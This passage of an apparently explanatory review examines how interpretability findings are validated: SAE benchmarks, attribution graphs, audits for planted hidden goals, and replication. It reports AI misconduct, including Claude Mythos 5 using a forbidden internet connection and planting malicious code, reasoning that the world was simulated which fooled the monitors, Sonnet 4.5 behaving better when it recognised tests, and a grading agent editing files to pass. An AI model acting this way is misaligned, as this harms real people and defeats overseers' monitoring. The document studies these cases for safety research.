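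These four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often compare small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variance came from the variant, the training seed and the point in training. He counted a score as informative if the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance, which pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand trials.

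Only seven scores passed. Four were core metrics: three measures of reconstruction and the share of features that ever activate. The other three were sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL's disentangle score. In sparse probing with one feature, the metric in the invented comparison above, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%, and a different variant won with each seed. Running the evaluation five times would therefore show that SAE A beats SAE B, but not that A's design is better.

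The number seven is approximate because the noise simulation treated every snapshot as independent, whereas snapshots from one training run share a seed and resemble each other. This matters most for RAVEL, where the seed accounted for 26% of the variance and the variant for 25%, and rankings from different seeds hardly agreed. The problem is smaller for both versions of sae-probes, where the seed accounted for 8% to 9% of the variance.

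Another possibility is that the four variants are about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric would not separate them. They do differ in reconstruction, since those scores ranked them in the same order with every seed, but SynthSAEBench showed that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether features are right. The failure to separate the variants is a practical problem for anyone choosing between similar SAEs, but it does not prove that 27 scores are defective.

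Chanin judges sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested. He attributes this to its 113 datasets and its method of tuning each probe, and recommends using more datasets for the other metrics too. More datasets should make scores less noisy, but they can't make a metric sensitive to something it doesn't measure. The SAE with the shuffled decoder would lose no points on sae-probes, however many datasets the metric used.

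### Whether to optimize a proxy nobody can validate

The argument for optimizing these scores anyway is that having no shared benchmarks is worse. *MIB* points out that before they existed, researchers often compared new methods with older ones on tests they chose themselves. A large gap on a common test can be informative even if the test is imperfect. For example, DAS's nine-point lead over selected neurons is harder to dismiss than a 0.02 gap between two SAEs.

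Optimizing for a proxy favors whatever the proxy fails to penalize. Matching pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting overlaps between features, and a non-linear map can score well on interchange interventions by learning the variable itself. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the score would report progress. Chanin worries that better SAEs would have to come from many modest improvements, and that if the noise is larger than each improvement, researchers will adopt some changes that do nothing and discard others that help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

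Researchers can't fully validate a proxy metric on a language model, but they can reject one that gets easy cases wrong. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE should score higher than every trained one, and SCR is ruled out because it fails this test. An SAE with a shuffled decoder should score lower than the intact SAE. RAVEL detects the shuffling but sae-probes doesn't, so the two are more useful together than alone. But SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B, so anyone who studies another model and follows Chanin's advice has no metric from the audit that tests the decoder's directions. The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are controls of the same kind, and researchers who propose a new metric could report its scores on all of these controls.

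If a metric passes such checks, researchers could justifiably use it to discard methods that do badly, but not to choose a winner among methods with similar scores, particularly on one model and one task. To choose a winner, they need a result that matters whether or not anyone knows the true features. AxBench, for example, scored the text that a steered model wrote and compared it with the results of prompting the model instead.

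## Production models, and usefulness as a standard of evidence

AI companies can try interpretability methods on the models they sell and judge the methods by whether they help with a real problem, such as working out why a model misbehaved. The weights are private, so few outsiders can check the results, and readers depend on the company's own account of its tools, controls and failures.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

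*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) presents ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, including the study of rhyme planning. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of some of the steps between a particular prompt and the model's output.

To draw a graph, the researchers first build a "replacement model". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, describes how they substitute a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP blocks. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

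$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains what those features write to layer $\ell$.

The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as an "error node" and copy the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections force the output to match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

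With the attention patterns fixed, the features' contributions to one another add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 0.9 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.6 from a Texas feature and 0.5 from error nodes. The graph then explains three quarters of the feature's input, but not the quarter that comes from error nodes. It also can't show why the attention heads attended where they did. The researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand, so the finished diagram partly reflects their judgement.

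"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats each attribution graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the Texas features should have made no difference. The swap is less informative about how much the answer normally depends on the path through Texas, because strong enough California features could override both paths.

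Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the count on Haiku. Still, most studies offer less, and readers of the published examples can see from the estimate that about three prompts failed for every one that worked.

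People outside Anthropic can use the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, with examples of multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both topics are among the ten in the Haiku study. The examples are evidence that such mechanisms are not unique to Claude, but they use chosen prompts and give no success rate. Small models are also poorly suited to checking some of the other findings, because a one-billion-parameter model's failure to plan rhymes would be weak evidence about whether Haiku plans them.

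### Looking for a planted goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a model, so they knew the right answer before anyone looked for it. They trained the model on invented documents about the errors of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these errors, and it began adding chocolate to dishes where it doesn't belong. It also exploited errors that the documents described but that it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits.

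Four teams that did not know the goal investigated the model:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data and SAE features | Both found the goal |
| One | Weights and training data, but no SAE features | Found the goal |
| One | Ordinary use through an interface | Did not find it |

According to a summary of the study in the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the team without SAE features found the goal by writing the start of the model's reply and having the model complete it. The opening was a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention.

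The exercise shows that SAE features were not necessary. It can't show how much they helped, because the team that failed lacked the features, the training data, and the ability to write the opening words of the model's responses. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the results. Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques, used by people who knew the goal, and found data analysis and SAE features the most effective. Searching the data for keywords worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. Knowing the goal weakens the whole comparison, because it also makes revealing features easier to recognize.

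A goal that emerges gradually from millions of rewards may be much harder to find than a planted one. Here the training data contained documents that described the errors the model later exploited, so a search of the data could find them directly. A goal that wasn't planted might have no such documents behind it, and perhaps no single feature that is easy to label.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026), a larger successor to the exercise, partly supports this. It planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and used an AI agent as the auditor. Models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. If the method of planting changes the result this much, a success rate on planted goals should not be taken as an estimate for natural ones. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only generated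 varied prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the agent's results.

### Evidence from inside a real incident

Investigators of a real incident can't check their conclusions against a known answer, because nobody planted the misbehaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to steal a secret from a fictional company. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

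Throughout the incidents, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted this description and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

The investigators changed their minds largely because of experiments on behaviour. They restarted the model from points in the transcript, edited what it had seen and watched what it did next:

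| Test on Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh copies judged each piece of evidence on its own | 79% looked real to them; the original reasoning clearly treated 1% as real |
| Extra signs of a real internet, just before the model settled on its plan | Remarks that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| One line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
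| A reminder to stay within the task's scope | The model stopped 90% of the time straight after it, and 40% when three turns had passed |

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 couldn't recognize a real system. They also make it unlikely that a little more doubt would have stopped the attack. Belief still mattered at the extreme, because the unambiguous line stopped the uploads. In 22% of the runs with that line, though, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

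Anthropic then examined the model's activations with two tools. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences where the model described the environment as simulated, activations resembled those before words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), generates a paragraph describing an activation. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation during 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions included language about something being real, and the surrounding text contained no such language.

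We can't tell whether the 19% reflects what the model secretly believed without knowing how often NLAs give the same description when a model really is in a simulation. Some of the descriptions may also concern the input rather than the model's beliefs, a problem that probes share. For example, one description was that a real payment page had loaded, but a network can represent the signs of a genuine page without concluding that the page is genuine.

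NLAs also described about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalizations. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" may just describe the text.

The investigators tried to exclude this kind of false alarm for another model, an internal one that had broken into neighbouring systems. They found the rationalization signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and in none of the answers in which it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. The model had said it would not attack in 225 answers, which leaves 15 in which it did not carry on. If those 15 were the comparison group, a signal equally common in both groups would still be absent from all 15 about 48% of the time, so the group would be too small to reliably rule out a false alarm.

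Anthropic says the internal evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements differed from its internal state. This assessment fits the data and is noticeably more cautious than the system card for Mythos 5, the technical document that accompanied the model, which reported that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that reckless actions are transgressive. In the later investigation, Anthropic could not determine whether the model had a sincere but biased belief in the simulation or was telling a convenient story it did not believe. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

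Outsiders can repeat the behavioural part of such work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. In the most severe run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This result, obtained without access to activations, supports the main finding of the September investigation.

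Newer Claude models behaved better in these tests, and neither organization's work ruled out awareness of being tested as the reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from this awareness. Behavioural tests alone can't easily settle this, because a model that behaves well only in tests looks the same in a test as one that always behaves well.

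### The case for judging methods by practical tasks

Anthropic had run into this problem a year earlier. When it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for awareness of being tested. When they steered the model away from that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

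Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this as their leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had only a very incomplete understanding of it, and one pair of prompts gave them a better tool than SAEs had after years of work. The model's true rate outside tests could be higher than the 8%, because steering removed only part of its awareness of being tested, or lower, because steering may have disturbed the model in other ways. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that telling these effects apart is a core difficulty. Steering with random directions would again be a natural control.

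They recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. Researchers should begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and turn to more complex ones only when those fail.

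The argument comes partly from the team's disappointment with SAEs, which they spent much of 2024 working on. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller but nonzero error meant. They learned more from practical tests, including the one in which SAE probes were no better than ordinary probes at detecting harmful prompts. They still think SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda again used the steering of Sonnet 4.5 to argue that simple methods can beat complicated ones.

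Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research that should affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

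Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than disappointment. Companies rely heavily on reading what models write, and this may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the attack because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated had persuaded them too.

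Neither team's change in priorities is evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible. DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and argues only that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Lindsey still includes basic research on how models think and generalize in his team's directions.

### Whether the task resembles the case that matters

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, agrees with its general direction but finds a central gap. The post recommends that researchers look for flaws in their own proxy tasks, but it doesn't explain when or how this should happen, or who should do it. A task could therefore stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing.

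Nanda, Engels and colleagues had foreseen part of this. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a strategic liar. They recommend testing on different kinds of data, repeatedly comparing the task with the goal, and changing the task when the two diverge.

That works if someone can think of the case that matters and build it. Before the PyPI incident, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A monitoring method could have passed every available test and still been useless during the incident. Afterwards, Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models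 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is rightly cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

The objection applies to anyone who treats a score as the goal, but it does not favour reverse-engineering over practical tasks. A circuit in GPT-2 small is also a stand-in, usually a more distant one than a misbehaving commercial model.

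### Whether success establishes an explanation

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticizes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for rewarding research that beats a baseline, even if it doesn't produce understanding. The critique argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of studying a model's internals, but have to compete with methods that don't. It cites NLAs as a tool that fails because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and because the description may be made up.

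Usefulness can be misleading evidence when a fix works for unknown reasons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary results, includes a study of multiple-choice questions that put Claude 3.5 Haiku under what the researchers call harm pressure. Steering a single feature raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The gain is useful whatever the feature represents, but it doesn't show why steering worked, so the researchers also had to examine other explanations.

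Nanda, Engels and colleagues can reply that a proxy task can be a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong, not only a performance score. For instance, if one direction controls refusals, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. Another proxy task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. They also count searching for a planted goal as a proxy task about understanding.

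This answers the charge that they have abandoned understanding, but the prediction about refusals could also come true if refusals depended on several directions and removing just one stopped the refusals. The best tests on Mythos 5 distinguished between rival explanations. For example, the model might simply have been unable to recognize real systems, or it might have read the evidence in a biased way. These explanations predict different answers from a fresh copy of the model, and the fresh copies gave the answer that only bias predicts. A score on a practical task would not have distinguished between the two explanations.

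### Research that pays off late

Some researchers object to demanding quick results at all. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and they might never have found those theories if they had pursued only what looked likely to work within ten years. The commenter also worried that new researchers would give up on a deep theory of intelligence before they knew what they were giving up.

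Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that many people think such steps can reduce the risks from AI substantially. Nanda, Engels and colleagues add that even long-term research goes faster when researchers have intermediate results to check it against. They leave room for curiosity but suggest limiting open exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task to validate what they have found.

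The examples of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence because they are famous successes and leave out the equally curious people who spent their lives on ideas that led nowhere. This happens in interpretability too, as with the year DeepMind spent on SAE reconstruction scores. The recent record is mixed, however. Steering Sonnet 4.5 needed almost no theory, while attribution graphs grew out of Anthropic's long attempt to break models into interpretable parts. Two weeks would have been too short to tell whether that attempt was worthwhile, and after several years the graphs still gave satisfying insight for only about one prompt in four.

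## What published papers report, and the rules proposed for them

Anthropic researchers volunteered that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about one prompt in four. Anthropic published the study itself, so no journal or conference had asked for the figure. How much authors disclose about failed attempts and missing controls depends on their habits and on who checks the work, and both vary with where the work is published.

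### Where findings appear and who checks them

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020, in articles by OpenAI researchers about image networks. When this work turned to language models a year later, computational linguists had been interpreting such models since at least 2016. They published at their own conferences and had run a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the two groups nonetheless developed separately. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, or from outside machine learning, because they worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication, fearing it would speed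 up dangerous AI capabilities.

Checking differs by channel. At a conference, outside reviewers read the paper before it appears, but they seldom run the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) blames a lack of time and resources, and points out that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. A company that hosts its own articles decides which checks to run, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments if the model is private. Forum readers can object within hours of publication, if anyone takes an interest. Upvotes are a poor substitute for checking. *zroe1's Shortform* reports that a paper with over 100 upvotes on LessWrong was mostly false, but does not name the paper, so others cannot check the claim. On chat servers, corrections reach whoever happens to be reading. Lan and colleagues warn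 that such discussions are easily buried or deleted, and that newcomers have no good way to find them.

A finding can pass through several of these channels. Lange, Makelov and Nanda first described their "interpretability illusion" on the AI Alignment Forum in 2023. A longer paper followed, then a critical reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, and then a conference version with Geiger as a co-author. This public argument probably improved the work more than a single round of review would have.

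Peer review does not guarantee that a circuit will pass later statistical tests. Shi and colleagues applied their three statistical tests to published circuits. The IOI circuit, which had appeared at a major conference, failed all three, and the circuit for completing Python documentation, which its discoverers had posted on the AI Alignment Forum, passed one. Two circuits are too few to determine whether conference papers or forum posts are more reliable.

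The separation of the two communities also led newcomers to overlook earlier work. By 2019, computational linguists had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had proposed baselines to address this. Heap and colleagues applied the same kind of control to SAEs in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe list further cases in which newcomers reinvented a method or credited it to the wrong paper. They write from the older community's side, and their complaint about missing citations is partly about credit. The history of probing supports their case more strongly, because the older literature on it contained a warning that later researchers needed.

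The gap has since narrowed. Interpretability researchers began submitting to general machine-learning conferences in 2023, and BlackboxNLP hosted the 2025 competition on the MIB benchmark. Informal publication is still common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses colours to separate formally published work from work without peer review. The colours are useful, but they don't show what the reviewers checked.

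### Replication as organized work

Many replications of interpretability results have been by-products of other projects. Miller and colleagues reimplemented the IOI circuit to study how ablation methods affect its score, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the coset experiments while developing a rival account. Researchers have little reason to check a result for its own sake because, as Lan and colleagues note, such work brings little prestige, particularly if it concerns a small part of someone else's paper.

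Second Look Research tries to change this by producing open replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, apparently its founder's plan for the group, explains the approach. Rerunning an author's code reveals little, because it should reproduce the published numbers almost automatically. The replicators instead build the experiment from scratch using the paper's description. They then check, for example, whether the effect survives a statistical test, whether it occurs in more than one family of models, and whether the code has limitations the paper omits.

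The plan says replicators should not hunt for bad papers, because people assigned to find bad papers will find some whether or not the papers are bad. It predicts that most replications will confirm the original with at most two very minor issues. If a replication fails, the replicators may have made the mistake, so the plan has them ask the original authors for help before publishing.

The group plans to choose papers by their influence, how much other research depends on them, their difficulty and recency, and whether they seem unlikely to replicate. These criteria are sensible for a small budget, but they make the group's eventual failure rate a poor estimate of the field's. One completed replication, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, confirmed an earlier result about models' written reasoning across 11 models from six families, but it did not involve circuits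 or SAEs.

A commenter on the plan asked for an example of an important paper that went unquestioned for so long that an early replication would have saved real effort. The plan's author named a study of adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, whose authors later conceded that parts of the write-up were misleading. A case from interpretability may fit better. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that InceptionV1 stored a car feature among dog neurons for later neurons to recover, which helped persuade researchers that superposition was common. Six years later, Cammarata reported that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. How much effort an earlier check would have saved depends on whether language models use superposition, which is still disputed.

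Another commenter suggested that AI companies already replicate the results they intend to use. The author doubted this and added that even if they do, private replications do not help anyone outside the company.

### An audit of stated assumptions

Before repeating an experiment, a reader can check whether the paper states the assumptions its conclusion depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. For example, someone who ablates a head, sees no change and concludes that the head plays no part is assuming that no backup head took over.

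Lin and Liu borrow from economics the common practice of stating the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from data. They argue that interpretability papers often report a good score, such as for faithfulness or interchange accuracy, as a substitute for stating these assumptions. They call this "validation metric substitution".

Their main audit covers ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing:

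| Question | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the main text have a section on identification assumptions? | None do; six discuss assumptions in part, and four have no explicit statement |
| Does the paper test whether its causal claim could be false? | None fully; three include a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in five, partly in three, no in two |

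An extension to 30 papers also found no section dedicated to assumptions. Two people coded these papers independently, using only the titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract cannot show whether the main text contains such a section, so this result shows little more than that no abstract mentioned one. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but it had only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. They say the audit cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

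The two coders often disagreed. On how well each paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each coder had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The reported kappa of 0.26 implies that $p_e$ was about 0.42, so the coders agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. A score replaced the assumptions in 19 or 26 of 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear current papers are. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little information to code.

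Some of their descriptions of the papers are also wrong. They write that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but that study used a one-layer transformer. They say the IOI circuit has 10 attention heads, but it has 26. They also criticize the IOI paper for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only after the paper came out.

Lin and Liu's coding of the IOI paper is harder to defend than these slips. In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported a large failure that they could not explain. Yet Lin and Liu code the paper as having no test that could have shown its claim to be false, and as not stating that the circuit is complete. A reader learns more from the failed test than from a statement that completeness is assumed.

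None of this undermines the finding that the papers lack a dedicated section. The field has no such convention, so the finding is easy to believe, but it isn't very informative. The four papers with no explicit statement at all are better evidence of a problem, and other researchers could check them because Lin and Liu released their reasons for each decision.

### Agents that run the code

Readers cannot tell from a paper alone whether its code does what the paper describes. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to replicate the finding independently, and tests whether it holds on new models or data. The system records the results on checklists of yes-or-no questions.

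The evaluation covered 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, of which 10 were attempts to replicate known results and 10 were answers to open questions. The other 10 were code repositories by human researchers. More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

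Because two thirds of the outputs came from AI agents, these percentages are not failure rates for published interpretability research. The scoring was also strict. The system evaluated each output three times, and a single failing run counted as a failure. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. With five items and three runs there are 15 chances of a false alarm, and a flawless study would fail at least one of them with probability

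$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

if the errors were independent. The reproducibility checklist also covered faults that don't stop anyone from reproducing a result, such as redundant code. Evaluators and humans often disagreed about this item, because the system objected to repeated blocks of code that human reviewers accepted.

One agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another agent, attempting to replicate the IOI result, wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent may have known the expected conclusion from its training data. Among the human repositories, one lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook file that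 would not open.

Human reviewers had found 87 issues using the same checklists. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. The 51 are probably not all clear errors. The reviewers were three of the study's authors, each output had only one reviewer, and some of the differences came from reading the checklist differently. The reviewers rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

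The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time, whereas versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45%. In one study, a human reviewer criticized an agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only after another model failed to load. Humans, in turn, noticed that an agent had presented an effect of +0.13 as a general result although it came from a single translation task.

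The system's tests of generalization were sometimes shallow. For example, it might check only whether early layers play a broadly similar role in a new model, which the human reviewers considered too weak. In early trials, it also occasionally edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and added stricter prompts.

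In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, with no access to the paper or its code, and had them design and run their own experiments. Three human experts and two language models scored the agents' use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. The human experts gave the Mechanist system average scores between 83% and 92% on the four measures, roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

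These scores measure how carefully the agents worked, so they don't mean that 83% to 92% of the claims were confirmed. An agent could score highly with a well-run experiment that contradicted a paper if it plausibly explained the difference. The design is a promising form of replication because an agent that never sees the original method can't copy its mistakes. But the agent might remember a well-known result, as the one with the failing IOI circuit may have done.

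For now, a failed automated replication is weak evidence against a paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) states that failures by its replication agent, Faraday, do not imply fundamental problems with the original work. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning papers in general, found that in 63 of 400 runs the agent reimplemented the experiment but did not check the result. The original authors can also be at fault. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the paper, so someone who followed the text would have run a different experiment.

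### Which errors each rule would catch

Researchers have proposed several rules for future papers. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, stress at least one of them, and explain what changes if they fail. Other proposals call for comparison with null models, for reports of how stable a result is under resampling (with a suggested overlap of 0.8 for circuits), and for tests on inputs that played no part in the discovery. Each rule would have helped in some past cases and missed others:

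| Rule | An error it could expose | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | Treating a direction learned by DAS as one the network normally uses | Assumptions that nobody thinks to list, such as that InceptionV1 is a typical network |
| Compare with null models | Crediting BERT with computing sentiment when probes on random copies do about as well | Choosing the wrong account of a trained permutation network |
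| Report stability | Presenting one IOI circuit in Llama when another method's circuit shares 1 of 14 connections with it | Fitting the Clock formula to a Pizza network, which would give a similar fit each time |
| Test on held-out inputs | Explaining Chinchilla's answer heads by label position, which only partly works with random letters | Leaving out one of two pathways that always give the same output |
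| Run the code | Calculating a score on only 20 examples | Ablating induction heads that also do another job |

Authors can follow the first rule just by writing down their assumptions, but the others require experiments whose results may contradict their claims. Stating an assumption is useful mainly if it leads someone to test it. For DAS, also patching the whole activation would have immediately exposed the problem in the disputed MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

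What a held-out test can reveal depends on which inputs the researchers hold out. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, so a random split would not have revealed the problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Suppose that in the sentences used to study a translation model, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could be detecting that the person is a doctor, which would suggest a bias about professions, or only that the person is male, which would not. More sentences of the same kind cannot show which property the neuron detects, but a sentence about a male nurse could.

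Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example shows why reproducing a result on similar data isn't enough, but under their standard each researcher still has to find the case, like the male nurse, that would expose a wrong explanation. A reporting rule could require authors to name at least one rival explanation and describe an input or intervention for which it predicts a different result. This would have been useful in the dispute over permutation networks, where most of the experiments fitted both accounts.

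### Review that continues after publication

All of these rules apply when a paper is being written, but researchers found many of the errors above later. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform where anyone can attach replications, negative results, partial results and corrections to a published claim. Reviewers would build a public record of their contributions, as programmers do on GitHub, which might encourage them to take part. The community would also debate guidelines on the platform and revise them as evidence accumulated.

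The proposal would also link each claim to the evidence and assumptions it rests on. If one of these turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims. After Cammarata's correction, for example, readers could have found every paper that relied on the car feature. Ordinary citations don't show whether a paper mentions the original study in passing or builds its whole argument on it.

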